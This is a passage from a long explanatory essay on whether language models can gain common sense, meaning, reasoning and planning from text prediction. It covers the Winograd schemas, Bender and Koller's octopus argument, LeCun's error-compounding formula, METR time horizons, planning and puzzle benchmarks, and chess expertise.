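They concluded that a large collection of English text "would likely not help much". They thought the statistical programs lacked background knowledge and the ability to reason with it.

The second step rules out only simple statistics, and a language model can use longer patterns. A program can take the test by writing out both readings, one ending "because the trophy is too big" and the other "because the suitcase is too big", and choosing the one to which the model assigns the higher probability. The model may have learned which is more probable from thousands of other sentences about packing, parking and trying on shoes.

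Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the sentence pairs, called a purely statistical victory "extremely unlikely" in *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2015). He wrote that if statistics were enough to resolve hard pronouns, he would be ready to believe they were enough for intelligence generally. Douglas Hofstadter, who had already changed his mind about chess, trusted the test less. In February 2011 he warned Davis by email that people would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for this one kind of sentence without addressing the problem of understanding.

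### How programs beat the test

The only Winograd Schema Challenge contest was held in 2016, with six programs and 60 pronoun problems taken from published writing. The best program scored 58%. According to NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the organisers awarded no prize and held no second round. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that most entrants had given their programs only the knowledge needed for the published examples, which did not help with new ones.

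Language models then improved quickly on the standard set of 273 sentences.

| Year | Model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A small language model | Ordinary text | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | Ordinary text | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT | Ordinary text, then pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa | Ordinary text, then 40,000 similar sentences | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Ordinary text | 88.3% |

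People scored 92% on 143 of these sentences.

Researchers found that 37 of the 273 sentences contained clues to the answer. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People often write about repairing roofs and hardly ever about repairing trees, so a program can answer without following the story. These clues can't explain the high scores, however. RoBERTa got about 246 of the 273 right. Even if it got all 37 right because of the clues, it also got about 209 of the other 236 right, or 89%.

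Memorisation is another possible explanation. OpenAI checked GPT-3's training text and found 132 of the test sentences in it, but the model's score was only 2.6 percentage points lower on sentences the check had not flagged. A group led by Yanai Elazar made the test stricter in several ways, such as giving credit only when a program got both sentences of a pair right, and scores fell considerably. But Elazar's group studied models trained specifically on pronoun problems, and Kocijan and colleagues point out that the criticism does not apply to models like GPT-3 that were not.

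Researchers released WinoGrande in 2019 to try to make the test harder. They paid members of the public to write about 44,000 sentences, then repeatedly trained simple programs on random parts of the set and removed the sentences that most of these programs got right. About 12,000 remained. RoBERTa scored 79% on them, compared with 94% for people, but within two years another model had reached 91%. Kocijan and colleagues think the set is poor because more than half of the filtered sentences had lost their twin and some give away the answer, such as one saying that square tablecloths could not cover round tables "because the tables/tablecloths were square".

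The test's designers accepted that programs had beaten it, but not that the programs had common sense. They said they had wrongly assumed that a machine must do a task the same way people do.

They may have retracted slightly too much. When a model gets the trophy sentence right, the sentence may never have required common sense, or the model may have a little of it. Kocijan and colleagues prefer the first explanation because the models of the time failed in other ways, such as often being unable to pick out the right explanation for a correct answer. These failures are good evidence that the models lacked common sense in general, but weaker evidence that they used none on the trophy sentence. In 2015 Davis had opposed asking contestants to explain their answers, partly because people do it badly too. He gave the example of a sack of potatoes on top of a bag of flour. Everyone knows which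 to move first, but few can say much about why.

### The octopus

The linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller made a more general argument just as language models were beating these tests. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), distinguish form from meaning. Form is whatever anyone can observe of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), in which *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker can use it to get across. Understanding *e* is working out *i*. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

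1. What speakers want to get across concerns things outside language, such as a window they want someone to open.
2. A model trained only to predict text sees every *e* and never an *i*.
3. The expressions by themselves don't show which *i* goes with which *e*.
4. So the model can't learn meaning, however much text it reads.
5. People keep finding new things to talk about, so a sufficiently sensitive test will expose a model that lacks meaning.

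Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story in which two English speakers on separate desert islands exchange messages by telegraph. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and eventually cuts in, pretending to be one of them. Its small talk is convincing. But when the islander at the other end sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!" Then she writes that a bear is chasing her and that she has some sticks and needs to make a weapon. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, and they say it would fail here.

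They tried the last message on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Given a more careful prompt, it suggested punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals". In five attempts, it gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They wrote that the sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM" (language model).

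That prediction was already wrong when they presented the paper in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had reported that GPT-3, trained only on text, got every two-digit addition in its test right after seeing a few worked examples. That summer, the writer Gwern Branwen tried Bender and Koller's prompts on GPT-3 and got much better results than GPT-2's. Current chatbots give sensible advice about the bear and explain how to build a catapult out of rope and coconuts, although the octopus example is probably in their training data.

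A program that has learned a general way to add doesn't need to store each sum, and one that has learned which materials bend, break or burn may be able to say something useful about a device nobody has described before. Bender and Koller thought that an octopus without access to meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, and Descartes assumed much the same about machines.

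They said it would "seem [to] contradict" their view if models trained on separate texts in two languages, with no paired sentences, came to translate as well as models that had the pairs. The alternative, they said, was that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Language models now translate very well, and their training text is overwhelmingly unpaired. But this isn't a clean test, because translations get into the text by accident. Researchers at Google found more than 30 million translated pairs in the training data of PaLM, one of the company's models.

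### What the argument says about meaning

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) uses the octopus story to examine meaning rather than to make a prediction. In its version, the islanders never notice the switch, and the paper asks whether the octopus's messages would mean anything in themselves or only to the person reading them. This version is close to Searle's Chinese room, and no performance by the octopus can settle the question. Bender and Koller's original story does make a prediction, and *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) also takes them to hold that complicated questions would necessarily expose the octopus.

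Without the prediction, the argument depends on how it defines meaning. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls it straightforward and convincing under some mainstream definitions, but not all. If meaning is a link between words and things, a system that has only ever dealt with words doesn't have that link.

One reply is that a word's meaning is largely its role in a network of other words. Knowing what "Tuesday" means is mostly knowing that it follows Monday, comes once a week, and so on, all of which a model can learn from text. This reply works less well for "red". The logician Gottlob Frege made a related distinction between what a phrase refers to and its sense, which is how it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus but differ in sense. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that a model's internal representations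 can arguably carry something like sense, but that the case for meaning in models is weaker if meaning is only reference.

Another reply is that patterns in text reflect patterns in the world, because what people write about coconuts, for example, depends partly on what coconuts are like. There is some evidence for this. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and a model trained on pictures does the same for images. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a mapping from the first kind of list to the second can find the right visual concept for a word. This is like taking two maps of the same towns, one marked with names and the other with photographs, and turning one over the other until each name lines up with the right photograph.

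The mapping bears directly on Bender and Koller's claim that the octopus couldn't pick out which of several objects in front of it a word refers to. The text model still can't do this alone, since someone has to supply the pictures and the mapping. But if it lacks only a simple mapping, then it had already learned a good deal from text about how the objects resemble and differ from one another.

There may be limits to what a program can learn about meaning from text alone. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) mathematically analyzes a learner whose only information from text is which expressions people assert to be equal, much as a line in a computer program may check that two values match. The learner can work out which expressions mean the same if every expression has the same value wherever it appears. But if values can change with context, as the value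 of "here" does, there are languages for which no program can do this. The result concerns the worst case, and a model can be useful without getting every case right.

Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) argue in *The Singleton Fallacy* that the octopus in Bender and Koller's story is a strange stand-in for a program that starts out knowing nothing, because an octopus that joins a conversation out of loneliness must already know what communication is. They also believe that a language model could in principle master language much as a person does. Bender and Koller could accept the objection to the octopus and tell the story with a machine on the cable instead.

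In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave the argument its best-known name when they called a language model a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). They meant that it strings together pieces of language according to how likely they are to go together, without reference to meaning. Most of their paper is about other things, including the energy that training uses and the prejudices that models pick up from the internet. People now use the phrase for the cruder claim that models can only repeat what they have read. The proofs of open conjectures described earlier, if correct, refute that claim. The original claim about meaning might still be true, since it depends on the same definition as the octopus argument.

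### LeCun's table and Chomsky's sentences

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave an unusually precise example on Lex Fridman's podcast of something he thought text could not teach. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. He believed that no text in the world explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it, because it would lack the experience of watching things move.

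By early 2023 people were posting correct answers from ChatGPT. The podcast may have entered the training text by then, but models also handle variations such as a cup on a tray or a box on a trolley. LeCun may well have been right that hardly anyone states the fact outright, but text can still convey it, because people write that someone bumped a table and the glasses spilled, or that a waiter carried six plates on a tray. LeCun's argument assumes that the learner must find each fact stated explicitly, as Dreyfus had assumed about digital computers.

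LeCun later made a better argument, about quantity. He estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, with about 20 million bytes a second reaching the brain from the eyes:

16,000 × 3,600 × 20 million ≈ 10^15 bytes.

A large language model of the time had trained on about 10^13 pieces of text at two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes, about a fiftieth as much. But most of what the eyes send is repetitive, since a room looks nearly the same from one second to the next. Children born blind receive far less data and still learn what happens to a cup when someone pushes the table it is on. The comparison shows that there is plenty of data to learn from besides text, but not how much of it common sense requires.

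In March 2023 the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull published *The False Promise of ChatGPT* in The New York Times. They thought language models lacked the inborn grammar that lets children learn a language from little evidence, and could predict things but not explain them. Their main test sentence was "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that nobody can reason with John. In "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill", John is the one who won't talk. They wrote that a program "may well" miss the difference. Since "John ate" means that John ate something, the program might take the first sentence to mean that John is too stubborn to talk to someone.

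Readers who tried the sentence on ChatGPT reported that it gave the right meaning. Chomsky had used the sentence in a 1986 book, so linguists' discussions of it were probably in the training text. New sentences with the same structure, such as "Maria is too angry to write to", are a fairer test, and current models interpret those correctly too. In the essay's other example, a person can say that an apple will fall and also that it would not have fallen without gravity. The three critics called this kind of explanation thinking. Models readily produce such explanations. The critics could reply that the models are only repeating what people have said about gravity, but that objection is about how the models produce the answer, not about the answer itself.

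Some critics have said that languages no human could learn are just as easy for language models to learn as real ones. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small models on altered versions of English, some with scrambled word order and others with grammar that depended on counting words. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions, so the critics' claim was too strong. Later experiments with more languages found a less clear difference, and the question remains open.

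### Text alone is no longer the test

Most people who try these examples today use models that have learned from more than text. ChatGPT was already trained with human feedback when it was released in 2022, and GPT-4 could process images in 2023. Current models also learn from checked answers and from using tools such as web browsers and programming environments. If one of them correctly predicts what happens to a cup on a table, it may have learned this from pictures.

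Ma and Narayanan count much of this as grounding, because human feedback connects a model's answers to what people find better or worse, and tools let the model discover what its actions change. Bender and Koller had already said that their argument did not cover models trained on pictures or on sentences that people had labelled as following from one another. They even excluded from it models trained on computer code that includes tests of its own results, provided the makers equip the model to recognise those tests.

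The success of current models is therefore poor evidence against claims about text alone. The best evidence comes from GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text when it scored 88% on the trophy sentences and added two-digit numbers. These results refute the specific predictions of Levesque and of Bender and Koller. LeCun's prediction is harder to judge, because people tried his example on models that had also learned from human feedback. That feedback probably contained little about pushing tables, so the models must have learned about it mostly from text.

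### Where models still lack physical common sense

Kocijan and colleagues observed that AI systems are more likely to fail when discussing concrete things, such as a pot that someone knocks off a counter, than when discussing abstractions, such as consciousness. Later tests support this, although the gap has been narrowing.

SimpleBench is a set of about 200 trick questions in text. In one, someone frying an egg adds several ice cubes to the pan each minute. The question includes enough numbers to calculate how many went in, but the task is to say how many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The answer is none, because they melt. In late 2024 a small group of people averaged 84% on these questions, and the best model scored about 42%. A year later the best model scored 76%. The early models surely had the information that ice melts in a hot pan, since they would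 say so when asked, but they failed to use it when the question looked like arithmetic.

Models do worse when they have to keep track of space. *Thinking in Space*, a 2025 study by Jihan Yang and colleagues, tested models on videos of indoor rooms with more than 5,000 questions, such as how far the stove is from the door or which way to turn to reach the sofa. People got 79% on a sample of the questions, while the best model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, got 45% on the full set. Asking the models to reason step by step in words did not help, but having them first draw up a rough map of the room improved their answers about distances.

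Some of the same researchers later found that a program could answer many of these questions without seeing the video, for example by learning how big the rooms in the test usually are. So this test of spatial understanding had the same kind of flaw as the Winograd schemas, and the models' spatial ability may have been worse than their scores suggested.

In August 2025 Zhongang Cai and colleagues tested GPT-5 on eight sets of spatial questions. It did better than earlier models and came close to people at estimating sizes, but was far worse than people at imagining a scene from another viewpoint or working out how a flat sheet folds into a box. Models have since improved a great deal, so these results are a poor guide to the best current ones.

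All the models in these video and picture tests had trained on huge numbers of images as well as text, so a lack of pictures can't be the whole reason for their mistakes. They may need more video, practice at moving things and seeing what happens, or better ways of using what they have already learned. The ice cube example suggests that the last of these matters at least sometimes.

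## Language models, and the claim that predicting words cannot reason or plan

The doubts about common sense concerned what a language model can learn from. Other critics have focused on how it writes, one piece at a time and with no way to delete anything. They argued that such a machine can't carry out a long chain of reasoning or plan ahead, because it chooses each word before working out where the text is going.

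In principle, a perfect next-word predictor could produce whatever a perfect reasoner would write, because the probability of a whole text equals the probability of its first word, times the probability of the second word given the first, and so on. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) sets out this argument and the main reply, that real predictors sometimes make mistakes and the mistakes add up.

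### Errors that add up

In 2023 Yann LeCun turned that reply into a formula, in posts that the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. Suppose each word has a chance *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then an answer of *n* words is correct with probability

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

If *e* is 0.01 and *n* is 1,000, this is about 0.00004. LeCun wrote that training could make *e* smaller but could not eliminate the problem. The trade news site PPC Land reports that he was still calling such models "doomed" in September 2025.

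The formula assumes that a mistake is equally likely at every word, whatever came before, and that nothing the model writes later can undo it.

LeCun himself called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. If one text in ten has an error rate of 10% and the others have no errors, the average rate is still 1%, but 90% of the texts are completely correct. Real errors do seem to bunch together. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that models predicted the last digit of an answer better when they were given the correct earlier digits, which suggests that one wrong digit makes another more likely.

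The assumption that mistakes are permanent matters more. If a model repairs 99% of its errors, the effective rate falls to 0.0001 per word, and a text of 1,000 words is correct with probability 0.90. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes a model in which each step may knock the text off course or bring it back. If the chances are 1% and 50%, a long text is on course about 98% of the time (0.5 / 0.51), however long it gets. Miranda reports no measurements. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formalizes LeCun's argument, but it assumes that later words never bring a text closer to a correct one, which is the point in dispute.

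A contributor to the discussion in *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* gave a good reason to doubt that models could repair their mistakes. The contributor gave the example of ChatGPT analysing a chess game and writing that someone had captured the queen when nobody had. Chess books don't contain that kind of mistake, so the model had never learned to recover from it and carried on as if the queen were gone. The contributor thought that recovery would require a vast collection of models' own mistakes with corrections, which was "unlikely to ever exist".

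Reinforcement learning has since supplied something similar, because a model trained this way learns from its own successful attempts, including those in which it noticed and corrected a mistake. The resulting models, which companies call reasoning models, write out long working before they answer. OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024. Earlier models could sometimes correct themselves too, as Gwern Branwen pointed out in 2023, and *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) discusses that remark.

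LeCun also argued that a model does the same amount of computation for every word, so it can't think harder about a harder question. He expected systems that could plan to have a design "extremely different" from that of current language models. Reasoning models do think harder, by writing more, but they still write one piece at a time. LeCun seems to have been right that plain prediction was not enough, but wrong about how much the design would have to change.

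### How long a task models can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measurements of how models perform on longer tasks. It times skilled people on software tasks and runs each model several times on the same tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The "50% time horizon" is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The model may finish much faster than a person.

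The table gives METR's estimates, several of them as Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, rounds them.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

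The later figures are very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR added longer tasks in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is about 270-fold, or eight doublings. In LeCun's formula, halving *e* doubles the length that a model can manage at a given reliability. The formula therefore fits these results if the rate of uncorrected errors has halved about eight times. But the results count against his conclusion that the models are doomed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's main paper on the method, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and "ability to adapt to mistakes".

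A weaker form of LeCun's claim still holds, because models manage much shorter tasks when they have to be reliable. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original figures for the length of task GPT-5 could complete, 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. If fatal errors came at a steady rate throughout a task, the 80% figure would have been about 44 minutes, so GPT-5 did worse than that assumption predicts. On the same assumption, a model that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that nobody has such figures for 95% or 99% success. He also attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters, which would mean that the system around the model had changed as well as the model itself.

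METR's tasks are also a mild test of whether errors are permanent, because few of them punish mistakes heavily. METR includes this in its own list of ways the tasks differ from real work, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. A programmer can run the code, see it fail and try again, but someone who sends the wrong email can't take it back. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, on OpenAI's real internal research work, the length of task that models finish with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than expected from METR's trend.

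### Plans, multiplication and word problems

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argued that language models retrieve plausible plans without working them out. His group tested this with Blocksworld puzzles, in which a robot hand moves one block at a time until the stacks match a given arrangement. A program checked every step of the model's plan.

The group also disguised the puzzles by renaming the actions. For example, picking up a block became "attack". The rules stayed the same, so a system that plans from the rules should do equally well on both versions.

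| Model | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 63% | 1% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |

The results for the older models are strong evidence for Kambhampati's claim. The early version of o1 did far better, but it solved only 24% of puzzles that needed at least 20 steps, and it often gave plans for unsolvable puzzles. An ordinary planning program solves every solvable puzzle almost instantly. Kambhampati's group regarded o1 as a new kind of system because of its reasoning training. In 2025 Augusto Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as LAMA, a well-known planning program, but fewer when they disguised the names in the tasks.

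An experiment in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* suggests why training on finished text can fail to teach planning. The model is given a map with several roads leading out from a centre and must write the route from the centre to a given town. Only the first step is hard, because after that each place has only one way onward. During training the model always receives the correct first step before predicting the second, so it learns to follow a road but not to choose one. After training, it picks a road more or less at random. When the researchers had the model write the route backwards from the town, it learned the task easily, which shows that the failure came from how the training presented the task.

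In 2023, Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-4 on multiplication. It multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, two four-digit numbers 4% of the time, and two five-digit numbers never. They argued that models match fragments of calculations they have seen, and that errors accumulate as the calculation grows. GPT-4 probably had no reliable method for the larger numbers, because its accuracy fell faster than occasional slips would explain. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit products, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16. A slip rate that gives 59% accuracy over nine steps would give 39% over 16.

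The following year, Yuntian Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2, a much smaller and older model than GPT-4, to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. They first trained it with the working written out, then gradually removed the working. A next-word predictor can therefore learn long multiplication, although ordinary training hadn't taught GPT-4 to do it. A current model can also get around the limitation by running a program, but that doesn't show what the model can do alone.

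In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, which takes 100 school arithmetic problems and varies the names and numbers. The strongest models lost little accuracy, but some small ones lost up to nine percentage points, which suggests that they had partly memorised the originals. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis. Remarks like this lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points for GPT-4o, 17.5 for o1-preview and 65.7 for the most affected model.

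Mirzadeh's group concluded that models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. That is a reasonable explanation of the kiwi mistake, but the study did not test people, who may also assume that every number in a school problem matters. The reasoning model was among the least affected, as in Kambhampati's tests.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle whose size the researchers could adjust. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each size, and a program checked the full list of moves in each answer.

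Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks (31 moves) and began to fail with eight (255 moves). Every reasoning model's accuracy fell to about zero beyond some size. Near that size, the models also began to write shorter reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle did not help.

A model's success rate on the Tower of Hanoi can collapse suddenly without its reasoning breaking down, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that got each move right 99.7% of the time would complete 91% of puzzles with five disks, 47% with eight, 5% with ten and almost none with 12. However, Claude sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten, which a constant error rate does not explain well.

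Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that the model Claude Opus largely wrote, raised three objections:

1. The largest towers needed more text than the models could produce, and models sometimes stopped deliberately, remarking that the pattern continued.
2. Another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The study counted those cases as failures.
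3. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves, several models succeeded with 15 disks, though he ran only a few trials.

Shojaee and colleagues responded with a revised version that dropped the unsolvable cases and the towers of more than 12 disks. They pointed out that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40, long before any limit on length, and that models failed the river puzzle with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. This is a good answer to the objection about length, and Lawsen had already accepted that the collapse came well before the limit. When Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests without the impossible river puzzles, models still began to fail at around eight disks but solved very large river puzzles.

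Their answer about programs is only partly convincing. They argued, fairly, that models have probably seen standard programs for these puzzles in training, so letting a model use one would reveal nothing about its reasoning. But they also cited Searle's Chinese room to show that someone can use tools without understanding, which shifts the claim from what models can do to whether they understand.

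Later in 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had a small language model solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They supplied the strategy and asked for one move at a time. For each move they ran the model repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead. If a single run is wrong 0.2% of the time and errors are independent, the wrong answer wins the vote about once in 120 million moves. LeCun's formula also assumes independent errors, which make a single long answer fragile but voting effective. Most of the reliability, however, came from the system around the model.

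### Puzzles nobody has seen before

The Tower of Hanoi is over a century old, and language models' training data certainly includes text about it. François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued in 2019 that a system's skill reveals little about its intelligence if it has had unlimited practice. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new. He later described language models as huge stores of small programs learned from text. On this view, a model retrieves the program that seems to fit a task, so it should fail when no stored program fits.

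His test, ARC, consists of small grids of coloured squares. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be, for example, that every shape drops to the bottom of the grid. People find most of the puzzles easy. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024, although models had become much larger in between.

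In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% on Chollet's ARC-AGI test, and 88% when given far more computing power. Chollet called this a breakthrough, and suggested that o3 searched for a new solution while answering instead of retrieving an old one. He was right that making models bigger would not be enough. GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning training, scored only about 10% a few months later. But training a language model differently did work, and much sooner than most people who shared his view expected.

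Models improved much faster on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, where the best score rose from 3% to over 90% in fourteen months. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, replaces the grids with short games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve every game. The best model scored 0.5% at first, but GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game.

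Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own method for managing the model's memory. The lower figure is better for comparing models, since all models use the same harness for that score. The higher one shows how much of the remaining difficulty came from the software around the model. Companies can also train their models on similar puzzles, so high scores may overstate how well a model handles something completely unfamiliar. Still, the test puzzles are new, and a model that could only retrieve stored solutions should not do this well on them.

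### Research without a checkable answer

Unlike someone solving a puzzle, a researcher has to decide what would count as a right answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the main questions of two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an agent, a model that can use tools and act by itself. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional computing for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

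The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer called the choice of experiments "bizarre". The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work.

Before the study, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix. LeCun's argument implies something close to this, but it didn't happen. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines, and one found a statistical mistake that had briefly made its main result look reversed.

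The agents could undo small mistakes but not large ones, such as choosing a poor direction. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and weak tests. An AI reviewer that they could consult never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of review. The agents responded by adding caveats, and finished with more than half of their budget for running the model unspent.

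Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that a machine had written the papers, and they had their own preferred approaches to the questions. A single run with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways. Newer models seem to have the same weakness. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's tests of November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

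These failures more likely come from the models' training than from writing one word at a time, since the same models have proved open conjectures in mathematics while writing that way. A proof checker can mark millions of attempts, but nobody has a practical way to mark a million choices of research direction. If that is the reason, models should improve at such work once someone finds a good way to score it. If they don't, the critics' case will look stronger.

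## How far the machines' methods differ from human thinking

Most critics, and many of their opponents, have assumed that machines play chess or write prose in ways quite unlike a person's. Dennett objected that nobody knew enough about Kasparov's brain to be sure. Part of this assumption can now be checked, because psychologists have studied chess masters since about 1940 and researchers have learned to look inside neural networks.

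### How chess masters find moves

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players of different strengths to think aloud while choosing a move, and his book *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978) analyses what they said. He found no large difference in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. Masters considered better moves, while weaker players spent much of their time on bad ones.

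He did find a difference in memory. After looking at a position for five seconds or less, grandmasters and masters could put 23 or 24 of about 25 pieces back in the right places. Chase and Simon (the Herbert Simon who had forecast a computer champion) repeated the experiment in *Perception in Chess* (1973) with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. The table shows how much each player got right after one five-second look.

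| Player | Middle games (24–26 pieces) | Endgames (12–15 pieces) | Positions from a puzzle book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | 16 pieces | 8 pieces | 81% |
| Strong amateur | 8 pieces | 7 pieces | 49% |
| Beginner | 4 pieces | 4 pieces | 33% |

Chase and Simon also scattered pieces over the board at random. The master then did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. This suggests that the master did better on real positions because he recognised familiar groups of pieces, which Chase and Simon called chunks, and not simply because he had a better memory. A person can hold only about five things in mind at once, so someone who remembers 20 pieces must be remembering them in groups of four or five.

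The study tested only one master, which is weak evidence, but later work supports its main finding. *Expert Chess Memory* repeated the study and found that masters used even larger chunks. Strong players also keep a small advantage on random boards. A common estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 chunks.

It is less clear whether better players also search more. *Expertise in complex decision making* (2011) broadly supports de Groot. But in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) found that players looked further ahead as they improved. They used a kind of four-in-a-row, a simpler game in which it is easier to estimate how far ahead people look. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, welcomed this as a contribution to an ongoing debate.

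These experiments support Dreyfus's view that a master notices promising moves before calculating, but they give much less support to his idea that this requires a special awareness that digital computers can't have. If masters rely on thousands of patterns learned through practice, a neural network could plausibly learn something similar. Deep Blue clearly worked differently, since it relied on an enormous search.

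### Inside chess networks

A program that plays without searching works more like a master's first glance. Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe one in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They trained a network with 270 million weights to predict how Stockfish, which does search, would score each move. The network plays the move with the best predicted score, without examining the moves that could follow. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports a rating of 2895 for the network in fast games on the website Lichess.

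Ruoss and colleagues claim that their network plays at grandmaster level only against people, and those games were fast, which probably favours a machine that doesn't need time to calculate. The network also learned to judge positions from a program that searches, so in effect the search took place before the game instead of during it.

Such a network might only recognise patterns, or it might look ahead internally. Researchers have two main ways to find out. A *probe* is a small separate program that learns to read some fact, such as where a piece stands, from the numbers inside a network. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not use it. An *intervention* changes some of the numbers to see what happens to the output. One common kind works like this:

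1. Researchers run the network on a chess position.
2. They alter the position slightly, so that a different move is best, run the network again and save its internal numbers.
3. They return to the original position, but at one place in the network they substitute the numbers saved from the altered one.
4. If the network now chooses differently, its choice depended on what that place contained.

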